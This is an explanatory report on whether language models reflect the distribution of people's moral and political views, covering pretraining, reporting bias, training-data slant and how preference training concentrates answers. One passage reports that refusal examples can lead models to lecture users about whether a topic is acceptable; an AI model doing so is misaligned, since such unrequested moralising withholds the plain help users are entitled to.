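# Language models as mirrors of social norms: whether their answers and explanations reflect the views people hold

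## What it means for a language model to mirror social norms

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing that contains many judgments about how people ought to behave. When a user asks whether some behaviour is acceptable, the model's answer reflects some of these judgments, so researchers sometimes describe language models as mirrors of a society's norms. *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (2024) gives the usual explanation that models pick up the social and cultural biases in their training data, and examines how well they reproduce the differences between cultures that surveys record.

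*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' estimates with ratings from 555 Americans, who scored everyday behaviours from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). About 40 people rated each pairing of a behaviour with a place. For example, reading in church averaged 6.43, and four models' estimates of that average ranged from 2.35 (Claude Sonnet 4) to about 8 (GPT-5).

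Disagreement of this kind suggests that models may encode norms differently because their developers use different training data and different later training. If so, pooling the answers of several models, either into one estimate or into a list of views, might show more of the views people hold than any one model does. Disagreement among models is not enough to establish this, however. The four numbers for reading in church are all inaccurate estimates of the same average, not four different views. Pooling also adds little where models err in the same direction on the same questions, which is called error correlation.

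### What people do, approve of, and think others approve of

A social norm is a shared standard, usually unwritten, of how people should behave in a given situation. According to *Modelling social norms*, most definitions in the social sciences involve beliefs about what others do (descriptive norms) and beliefs about what they should do (injunctive norms). Either kind of belief can differ from how people behave or what they privately think.

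The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes cases where people's attitudes differ from their behaviour or from what they think others believe. In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere reported that anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread in the United States, but that people behaved tolerantly towards the Chinese people he observed. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call this misjudgment of what others believe pluralistic ignorance.

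The landlord example shows why it matters which of these a model is supposed to mirror. A model that learned mainly from what landlords wrote about their own practice could report near-universal acceptance, while one that learned from what they wrote about other landlords could report an even split. Both answers would reflect something real, but only the first would reflect what landlords approved of.

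Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) point out in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* that appropriateness ratings, such as those for reading in church, capture the injunctive side of norms. But Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate a behaviour are reporting their perception of the common standard more than their personal taste. If so, each rating is partly a guess about what others approve of.

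An average also doesn't show how much people differ. The distribution of views does, because it includes each view in a population and the share of people who hold it. The population also has to be specified. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms and found that some societies are more permissive in general, and others only about particular behaviours or settings. This report uses "compression" to mean understating how much countries, or the people within them, differ. A model can do this even if it gets a single country roughly right.

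### How a model comes by its answers

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Nobody tells it which opinions are correct. It learns whatever patterns help it predict the text, including who condemns what and in which words. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that the result is a model of a variety of language, meaning a population of texts defined by the writers' backgrounds, the setting in which they wrote and the period. This holds even if the developer cannot say which variety the corpus represents. If a model mirrors social norms, then, it mirrors them as they appear in a collection of texts, which reflects society only indirectly.

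A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions helpfully. If internet users have answered the same question many times and disagreed, the training objective rewards a base model for producing the competing answers in about the proportions in which they occur. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument, with the caveat that other features of a text may hint at which answer is coming. These are proportions of the text, so people who write a lot count for more than people who write little.

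Alignment training comes afterwards and shapes how the model behaves towards users. Developers show the model examples of good replies, train it towards replies that people or other AI systems rate highly, or give it written rules. Public chatbots have gone through this stage. Unlike the base model's training, alignment training does not reward the model for keeping disagreement in proportion. Sorensen and colleagues observe that training on human ratings usually fits the model to an assumed average preference and treats variation between raters as noise. They also cite the OpinionQA study, in which aligned models resembled the US public less than base models did.

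### Asking for a verdict, an estimate or a sample

A researcher can ask a model the church question in at least three ways, and much confusion in this area comes from treating the answers as the same kind of evidence.

One way to check whether a model mirrors social norms is to ask for its own verdict, such as whether it is acceptable to read in church. The model gives a single answer, often with an explanation. A single answer, however sensible, cannot match the views of a divided public. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, note that a model can match how often people give each answer without recovering the reasons they give. Another question is how faithful the explanation is, meaning how far it identifies what actually produced the answer.

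Another way is to ask the model to estimate a population's average answer, or the share of people who would give each answer. Strimling and colleagues described a group of US raters in their prompt and asked for the average rating to two decimals, with no comment. A good score is evidence that a model can predict people's ratings, but it doesn't show what the same model would advise a user who asked whether to bring a book to the service.

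The remaining way is to sample many answers from the model and compare their spread with that of human answers. To do this, researchers often have the model answer as a series of invented respondents, each with an age, a political party and other traits. Silicon sampling is the use of such answers in place of, or alongside, those of human respondents.

A model can describe a distribution correctly but fail to reproduce it in its answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Over 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they reversed the percentages, its single answer changed to B, so the model was responding to the instruction but not producing the mix. When they asked it to describe the distribution in one call, it returned 70 and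 30.

The same gap appeared with real opinions. On 100 questions from US surveys, Jang and colleagues compared two methods: pooling the answers of 100 invented respondents, and asking the model once for the percentages. The error, measured as the share of answers that would have to move for the model's distribution to match the survey's, was 0.46 for the invented respondents and 0.22 for the direct estimate. Part of the problem was repetition. When the researchers asked the same invented respondent a question 50 times, the answer never varied in 57% of cases. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already reported that models estimate opinion distributions more accurately than they sample from them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may sample better. Even so, a model may be able to estimate the spread of opinion well without its ordinary answers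 varying as people's do, so results from one method don't establish how it would perform on the other.

Some studies instead read off the probability the model assigns internally to each answer option. Wu and Bodhwani warn that option probabilities, sampled answers and self-reported percentages are different observations, and that researchers should not swap one for another.

### Measuring the match

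Distributional match is how closely the shares of a model's answers agree with the shares in a human population. For a yes/no question the simplest measure is the absolute difference in shares. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used it on 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum where commenters judge whether the poster behaved acceptably. They put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human judgments of it, then computed

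$$\Delta = |P_{\text{human}}(\text{acceptable}) - P_{\text{model}}(\text{acceptable})|$$

where each P is the share of "acceptable" answers. Zero is perfect agreement, and 1 means that every person said one thing and the model always said the other.

Questions with more than two answers need something more general, and a common choice is Jensen-Shannon divergence. In words: average the human and model distributions to get a midpoint, measure how far each of the two lies from that midpoint, and take the mean of the two results. In symbols, for a human distribution P and a model distribution Q,

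$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$$KL(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{M(y)}$$

where y runs over the possible answers. With logarithms to base 2 the result lies between 0 (identical distributions) and 1 (no answer in common). Some papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which gives larger numbers for the same data, so readers should check which one they are looking at.

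Coverage is the fraction of people's views that appear at all in a model's output, in whatever proportions.

Suppose that 60% of people find some behaviour acceptable and 40% do not. The table scores four imaginary models on that one question.

| Share of the model's answers that say "acceptable" | Majority right? | Absolute difference | Jensen-Shannon divergence (base 2) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
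| 100% | Yes | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 60% | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | Yes | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 40% | No | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1 |

The model that always answers "acceptable" and the one that splits 60/40 both get the majority right, so a study that scored only majorities would rate them equal. The model in the last row gets the majority wrong, yet its answers are closer to the public's split than those of the model that always answers "acceptable". Which of these two is the better mirror depends on whether one wants to know which side is larger or how divided people are.

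A model that gives only one answer also matches people more closely on questions where most of them agree. Always giving one side's answer produces a difference of 0.05 when 95% of people are on that side and 0.50 when people split evenly. Russo and colleagues found this general pattern. The models stayed close to people on dilemmas with near-consensus, but on the most divisive ones the difference for OpenAI's models rose to about 0.34, and even the best models often gave a single judgment, usually "acceptable". A study that draws mostly on uncontroversial norms will therefore tend to report a good match.

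Coverage is harder to measure in free text because someone has to decide what counts as a view and whether a reply contains it. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) bases both decisions on responses from 1,208 US participants. They voted on one another's statements about contested questions, and the researchers grouped participants by their patterns of agreement. Participants also rated how well each model's reply represented their own perspective. A view counted as covered if the group holding it gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

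This procedure found six views on gun control. A reply that represents only two of them, the call for stricter laws (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by about 5%), has a coverage of two out of six, or 0.33. Weighting each view by the share of participants who hold it doubles the score to about 0.66. Neither score is the true one, because the unweighted score counts a rare view as much as a common one, and the weighted score falls only slightly when a reply omits a view that few people hold.

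A model could also raise its coverage by listing every possible position, so Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the fraction of the model's views that people actually hold. They also recommend looking at more than one number because a small overall error can hide a missing answer. If people divide 70/20/10 over three answers and a model predicts 70/30/0, the prediction misplaces only a tenth of the total but leaves out the third answer entirely. Even a correct overall figure can hide errors about every group. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour something, and a model swaps the two figures. Its overall figure of 50% is correct, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

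### Range, proportion and steering

The measures correspond to different ideas of how a model should handle disagreement. Most later work uses the names that Sorensen and colleagues gave these ideas. Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers, typically in one reply. (In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.) Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population does. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective the user specifies, such as that of a religious community.

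An Overton-pluralistic model asked about reading in church would set out the main opinions and perhaps the reasons for each. A distributionally pluralistic model would give a short answer that varied from one call to the next. A steerable model would change its answer depending on whose church the user meant. But a change alone proves little because, as Wu and Bodhwani stress, naming a group may shift a model's answer to a stereotype. A test of steering therefore needs evidence of what members of the group think.

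Each idea has drawbacks. Presenting a range requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice creates false balance. Matching proportions reproduces harmful opinions at the rate people hold them, and it makes no sense until someone specifies the population. A neutral tone doesn't guarantee any of the three. For example, a bland centrist reply can seem fair to both parties while leaving out most positions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with separate ratings of political slant and found that people tended to see models that represented more views as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41, on only seven models).

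The distinction is crucial when pooling answers from several models. If three models each give a different answer to a question, the pool covers three views and gives each a third of the total, whether the public divides evenly or 90/8/2. A pool might therefore identify the views people hold without accurately estimating how many people hold each one.

### Word embeddings as a precedent

The idea that text-trained systems reflect social attitudes is older than chatbots. In the 2010s researchers studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan found that embeddings built from web text placed flower names nearer than insect names to pleasant words, and European American names nearer than African American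 names. Psychologists had already measured the same associations in people. In 2018 Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared embeddings built from text of successive decades of the twentieth century with US census records. They found that how strongly the text associated an occupation with women or men broadly tracked the share of women working in it.

Those studies showed that statistics of word use can reflect social attitudes, and changes in them, without anyone intending it. They found associations between words. Word embeddings don't produce judgments about whether a behaviour is acceptable, or reasons for those judgments, and they don't go through alignment training, so comparing them with a society was simpler than comparing a chatbot with one.

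## What training text records about norms, and what it leaves out

A pretraining corpus is the result of several selections. Some people write a great deal and most write little, web crawlers save part of what they publish, and developers discard part of what the crawlers saved. A model that learned the corpus perfectly would reproduce the effects of all three.

### Who writes and what developers keep

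Pollsters choose respondents so that the sample resembles the population. Developers of language models mostly take the text that is easiest to get, which Grieve and colleagues call convenience sampling. They argue that to build a representative corpus, developers would need to know which groups and settings a language includes and draw text from each.

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the public web and gives the copies away. Google built its C4 corpus from these copies, and two other widely used corpora, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, also come from them. Common Crawl says English is overrepresented in its data, and in December 2024 it launched a project that invites speakers of other languages to help correct this.

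English's share of the web depends on whether one counts websites or pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and Spanish at 6.0%. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, counts pages and estimates that about 20% are in English and 19% in Chinese. But on the million most visited sites, Chinese makes up less than 3% of pages. A crawler that favours popular sites would therefore collect much less Chinese than one that sampled all pages evenly.

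Not all of the text comes from individuals giving their own views. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of an open training corpus, CulturaX, for long passages that match news articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million such documents, only 1.64% of the total but about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of this material.

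Developers also filter for quality, and their filters don't affect all writers equally. The developers of GPT-3 trained a filter to recognise text from sources such as Wikipedia. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites a finding by Gururangan and colleagues that this filter tended to favour text from wealthier, larger and urban schools. *AboutMe* (2024) applied ten filters from earlier work to websites whose owners describe themselves, and found that quality filters removed text by people in some occupations more often than others. In *QuRating* (2024), selecting for writing style left fewer pages linked to YouTubers and hackers, while selecting for educational value left fewer linked to bands, DJs and drummers.

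*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) concludes that quality filters imply a judgment about which values are preferable, and notes that the developers of some corpora, including RefinedWeb, didn't use them. These studies measured whose text remains after filtering but not which opinions remain, and the effect on opinions could be smaller.

### What people leave unsaid

Even a corpus with a fair share of text from everyone would give a distorted picture, because how often people write about something doesn't match how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme call this gap "reporting bias" in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, a ratio of about 15 to 1. "Murdered" appeared more than four times as often as "hugged".

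Their explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be as informative as necessary but no more. People are therefore more likely to mention that a man has one leg than that he has two. People also write about what they care about, even when it is unsurprising. For example, a report on a forest fire will mention the homes destroyed but probably not the chipmunks. The bias also varies by genre, since sports pages and business newspapers overreport different things.

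Most of their examples are events and physical properties, but the reasoning also applies to norms. People rarely write that it was acceptable for someone to read quietly on a train. They are more likely to write about a passenger who shouted into a phone. Text may therefore contain little explicit approval of behaviour that nearly everyone accepts, and a lot of comment on behaviour that is contested or offensive.

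Text can still imply what people leave unsaid. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs, and that "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep daily. Similarly, an apology for being late implies a norm of punctuality, even though text overall makes lateness look far more common than being on time. A model can learn from such clues that a norm exists, but it can learn little from them about what share of people hold it.

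Larger models seem better at using indirect evidence, at least about physical facts. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) asked people for the typical colours of objects and compared their answers with colour mentions in text. The match was generally worse for objects with a single typical colour, which writers have little need to mention. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) report that smaller models such as GPT-2 amplified reporting bias, but very large ones could overcome some kinds of it. It would be optimistic to expect the same for the distribution of views. A banana is the same colour whoever writes about it, but opinions vary between people, and those who never write about theirs may leave no trace.

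### A worked example

Suppose that 70% of people accept phone calls on trains and 30% object, but that objectors write about it five times as often. Out of 100 people, the 70 who accept produce 70 pieces of text and the 30 who object produce 150. The text is then 150/220, or 68%, objection. More generally, if a share *a* of people object and each writes *k* times as much as someone who accepts, the share of objection in the text is

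$$t = \frac{ka}{ka + (1-a)}$$

In this society, objections make up most of the text once *k* passes 70/30, or about 2.3. A model that matched the text perfectly would answer "acceptable" 32% of the time, although 70% of people accept the behaviour. It would get the majority view wrong and understate acceptance by 38 percentage points.

Correcting the error requires knowing *k*, how many times as often objectors write as other people do, and that can be learned only from outside evidence, such as a survey. If 68% of a corpus is objection, then 68% of people object if both sides write equally often, but only 52% do if objectors write twice as often, and 18% if they write ten times as often.

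### Why pretraining copies the text's proportions

Sorensen and colleagues' argument that pretraining rewards a model for keeping competing answers in proportion follows from the training loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, averaged over the corpus. Suppose that the same opening words occur many times, and that a share *f* of the continuations object to phone calls while the rest accept them. If the model gives objection the probability *q*, its average loss is

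$$L(q) = -f\log q - (1-f)\log(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{f}{q} + \frac{1-f}{1-q} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = f$$

so the loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the frequency in the text. The same holds for any number of continuations. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) states the general identity, in which *p* is the distribution of the text and *q* the model's:

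$$H(p,q) = H(p) + KL(p\,\|\,q)$$

The left side is the expected loss. H(p), the entropy of the text, measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the model. The KL term is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The table gives the average loss in the train example for three models.

| Probability the model gives to objection | Average loss in bits |
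|---|---|
| 68%, the share in the text | 0.90 |
| 30%, the share in the society | 1.35 |
| 99% | 2.12 |

A model that matched the public's true split would have a higher loss than one that matched the text, so training would push it away from the public's split. The last row shows why minority positions in the text don't disappear. Giving almost no probability to something that occurs 32% of the time raises the loss sharply, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) accordingly describes this loss as a measure of how much of the text's distribution a model covers.

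Real base models show signs of this behaviour. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that if a model were systematically over- or underconfident, rescaling its probabilities would lower the loss, so training should remove the error. They reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model's confidence matched its accuracy well but the match worsened after reinforcement learning. However, a model can be well calibrated on average over thousands of questions and still have the wrong proportions on any one of them.

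### Where the copying breaks down

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems to test whether they copy the frequencies in their training text. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that copied frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the correct ones received 43.5% to 48.8%, depending on the model's size. Most of the shortfall came from the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the correct solutions received 59% in the 86-million-parameter model. The smaller models showed no such preference.

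Opposing moral views are probably more like the consistent false rule than the random errors, since each side tends to repeat the same few reasons. If so, a model should keep both sides in roughly the proportions found in the text. The analogy is loose, and Krestnikov also found one consistent rule that lost some probability, but could not explain why.

A model's learning depends on the style of the text as well as on how often a view appears in it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, gave pretrained models conflicting information. They found that the models learned faster from formal text with few spelling errors and favoured the information in it, and that this effect was stronger in larger models. A view that appears mainly in carelessly typed comments could therefore have less influence on a model than its share of the text suggests.

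Another limit is finite data. The result above assumes that the same context occurs many times, but most contexts occur once or never, and the model has to generalise from similar ones. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of those in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong. Opinions are more predictable than birthdays, because people who share one view often share others. But the probability a model assigns to a view that only a few documents express will still depend largely on what it learned from other people's writing.

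The prompt matters too, because how often a model gives each answer depends on the text that came before. Suppose the 220 pieces of text about phone calls come from a complaints forum, with 120 objections and 10 acceptances, and from travel blogs, with 30 objections and 60 acceptances. The same model should produce objections 92% of the time when the prompt reads like a forum post and 33% of the time when it reads like a travel blog. Both figures differ from the 68% in the whole corpus, and the second is close to the public's 30% only by coincidence.

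*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* notes that errors also accumulate as a model writes more. Even if its next-word probabilities are nearly right, the mix of views across many long answers may not be.

### Political content in open training data

Most companies don't publish their training data, so researchers who want to compare a model with the text it was trained on rely on the few developers who do. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed such comparison. Its 2026 revision covers OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three models whose training data don't overlap. For OLMo 3, it also covers the data from two stages of alignment training. Supervised fine-tuning uses example replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of a better and a worse reply.

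The researchers randomly sampled 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus and 200,000 from most of the others, and used all of the DPO data. They excluded code and mathematics subsets and any text that wasn't in English. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
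| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3 preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and by the widest margin in the data for the later training stages, although that data contains less political text overall. The true imbalance may be larger, because when the classifier was tested on news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Among documents from news outlets with a known slant, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets, but this is weak evidence because 74 of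 the 94 outlets on the list were left-leaning.

To compare the data with the models, they scored both on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state and restricting migration. A document could support an issue, oppose it or do neither. With S supporting and O opposing documents, the score for the data was

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. For the models, they used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. They put each statement to a model in six wordings, with 12 different instructions and 30 samples of each, which makes 2,160 answers per statement.

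The political stance scores of OLMo 3's base model correlated at 0.92 with those of its main pretraining corpus, and Falcon2's correlated at 0.88 with those of RefinedWeb. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The average over all pairs of model and dataset was 0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 correlated at 0.96 with its fine-tuning data, only slightly higher than before. So in two of the three families, the base model's political stances resembled those in its training text before any alignment training.

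### What such a correlation can show about cause

Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish that changing the data would change the model. Each correlation is also calculated from just eight points, so the uncertainty is large. For OLMo 3's base model, the 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.99.

The corpora are also very similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the eight issues. Dolma 3 and RefinedWeb correlate at 0.956, so a model that correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3 must correlate at about 0.76 or more with RefinedWeb, even if it never trained on RefinedWeb. Good evidence that training text influences models would come from corpora that differ and models that differ in the same way, but these corpora barely differ in political direction. Their similarity also suggests that filtering and curation do little to change the overall political direction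 of web text, even if they change whose text is included.

A high correlation also does not show that a model copied the text's proportions. If a corpus scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and a model scored 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the model's stances were three times as strong.

Ceron and colleagues didn't compare their corpora with public opinion, so the imbalance they found could in principle match the public's. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) used a public opinion survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. The survey had asked at least 1,500 people per case whether they agreed with the ruling. The researchers searched five corpora for documents about each case, had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the ruling, and asked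 eight chat models the survey questions.

Two versions of an earlier OLMo model correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus they had trained on. Most of the models showed no significant correlation with the surveyed public. These results fit the idea that models follow text where text and public opinion differ. But the evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers could pair only the OLMo models with their exact training corpus, and most models also correlated with corpora other than their own. Llama 3 70B's correlation with its approximate corpus (0.53) was statistically indistinguishable from its correlation with Democratic respondents (0.48).

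### Changing the data and retraining

The direct way to test for cause is to change the training text and see whether the model changes. Waight and colleagues note that training many large models from scratch on different mixes of text would cost too much, so they continued the pretraining of an existing model, Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese. They trained each copy of the model on one of three kinds of Chinese text: state-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or general web text. Every copy then received the same standard post-training in English.

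All three kinds of text made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on extra web text answered yes, but the one trained on scripted news answered no. The comparison with other state-controlled news is the most useful part of the design, because it separates the effect of the slant from the effect of training on more Chinese news about the same events. But text added at the end of training, in a language the model has barely learned, may have more influence than the same text mixed into the original corpus.

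Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied how often each opinion appeared in fine-tuning data. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They built 11 training sets, with one group's answers making up from 0% to 100% of the examples in steps of 10 points, and fine-tuned three base models on them. The more often a group's answers appeared in training, the more often the models gave that group's answers, even on questions not in the training sets.

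On questions that the training had covered, however, the models exaggerated the majority side instead of copying the proportions in the data. The exaggeration appeared in the full answer probabilities as well as the top answers. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to those proportions. The exaggeration is surprising because supervised fine-tuning uses the same prediction loss as pretraining, which should favour exact copying. Part of the reason may be that the training sets were small and repetitive, with 25 rewordings of each question. If pretraining on web text has a similar effect, a model trained on the 68% objection rate in the train example would object more than 68% of the time, even further from the 30% of people who do.

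## How alignment training changes the mix of views

Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing competing views in the proportions found in its training text. Alignment training, by contrast, is meant to make some replies more likely than others. Developers usually start with example replies, then use ratings and written rules, and each step introduces different people's judgments.

### Example replies

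In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the people who wrote the example replies. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that in early research on this method those people didn't represent the public, and that the data was almost entirely English. The examples also include refusals. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* that developers add refusals so that a model declines offensive requests, but that these examples can also lead the model to lecture users about whether a topic is acceptable.

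Another AI model often writes the training examples. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two popular datasets and tracked their answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. In one dataset, WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, 72.3% of the relevant replies were neutral. In the other, Alpaca, which a language model generated, 67% were supportive.

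The models' answers shifted toward these patterns quickly. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and was already close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca barely changed its share of neutral answers but raised its share of supportive ones by 15 points. Both datasets were meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions, with no particular aim for what they would say about immigration.

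Liu and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's leanings from replies that contain no opinions. They trained pairs of "teacher" models to lean in opposite directions, for example one towards Democrats and the other towards Republicans. Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller "student" models on the answers. For every test and every student model, the students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers'. A developer who trains a model on maths solutions written by another company's model might therefore also pass on some of that model's opinions, although the models used as teachers in practice probably differ less than these did.

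### Ratings and the reward model

Ratings let developers compare replies that the model has written itself. A rater, who may be a contractor, a user or another AI model, sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every reply a numerical score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply a rater will choose. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

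$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores mean that raters choose each reply half the time. An advantage of 0.2 means that they choose the higher-scoring reply 55% of the time, and an advantage of 2 means 88%.

Alignment training introduces the judgments of the raters and of the developer who instructs them. Raters judge whole replies, so a view can gain an advantage merely because the replies that express it tend to be clearer or more polite.

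### How a slight preference becomes near-unanimity

The developer next trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A model that did only this could drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the old model, meaning the model as it was before this step:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\, KL(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$$

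Here $y$ is a reply, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the model's probabilities before and after, and β is the strength of the penalty, which the developer chooses. The solution, which Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) restate in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that the old model expresses one view 60% of the time and the opposite view 40% of the time, and that replies with the first view score 0.2 higher. If *q* is the new probability of the first view, the developer is maximising

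$$0.2q - \beta\left[q\log\frac{q}{0.6} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.4}\right]$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\, e^{0.2/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, the exponential is e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1.5 to about 11, and the split becomes 92/8.

| β | The odds are multiplied by | New split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 65/35 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 69/31 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 92/8 |
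| 0.05 | 54.6 | 99/1 |

The raters in this example chose the first view only 55% of the time, yet after training the model gave that view almost every time. If the raters had favoured the other view by the same small margin, that view's share of the model's answers would have risen from 40% to 83%. The penalty limits how far training shifts the model, but it does not make the new split match anyone's opinions.

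The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real training may stop well short of it. Still, some aligned models give very concentrated answers, as GPT-4o did when Jang and colleagues repeatedly asked it the same survey questions. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's base model, so outsiders can't tell which stage of training caused this concentration.

A model's answers can also become more concentrated when raters don't prefer either of two views. Skobelev and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to favour replies that a base model is more likely to produce, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose this tendency adds 0.1 times the logarithm of a reply's old probability to its score. With β = 0.1, the formula then squares the old probabilities before rescaling them, so a 60/40 split becomes 69/31. Adding raters wouldn't fix this, because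 the reward model would be an accurate model of their taste.

### When raters disagree

A reward model gives each reply one number, so it can't record why raters disagreed. If 55% of them choose a reply, everyone may have been nearly indifferent, or there may have been two camps that each felt strongly. In both cases, that reply's reward is 0.2 higher than the other's, and the language model ends up favoring it 92 to 8.

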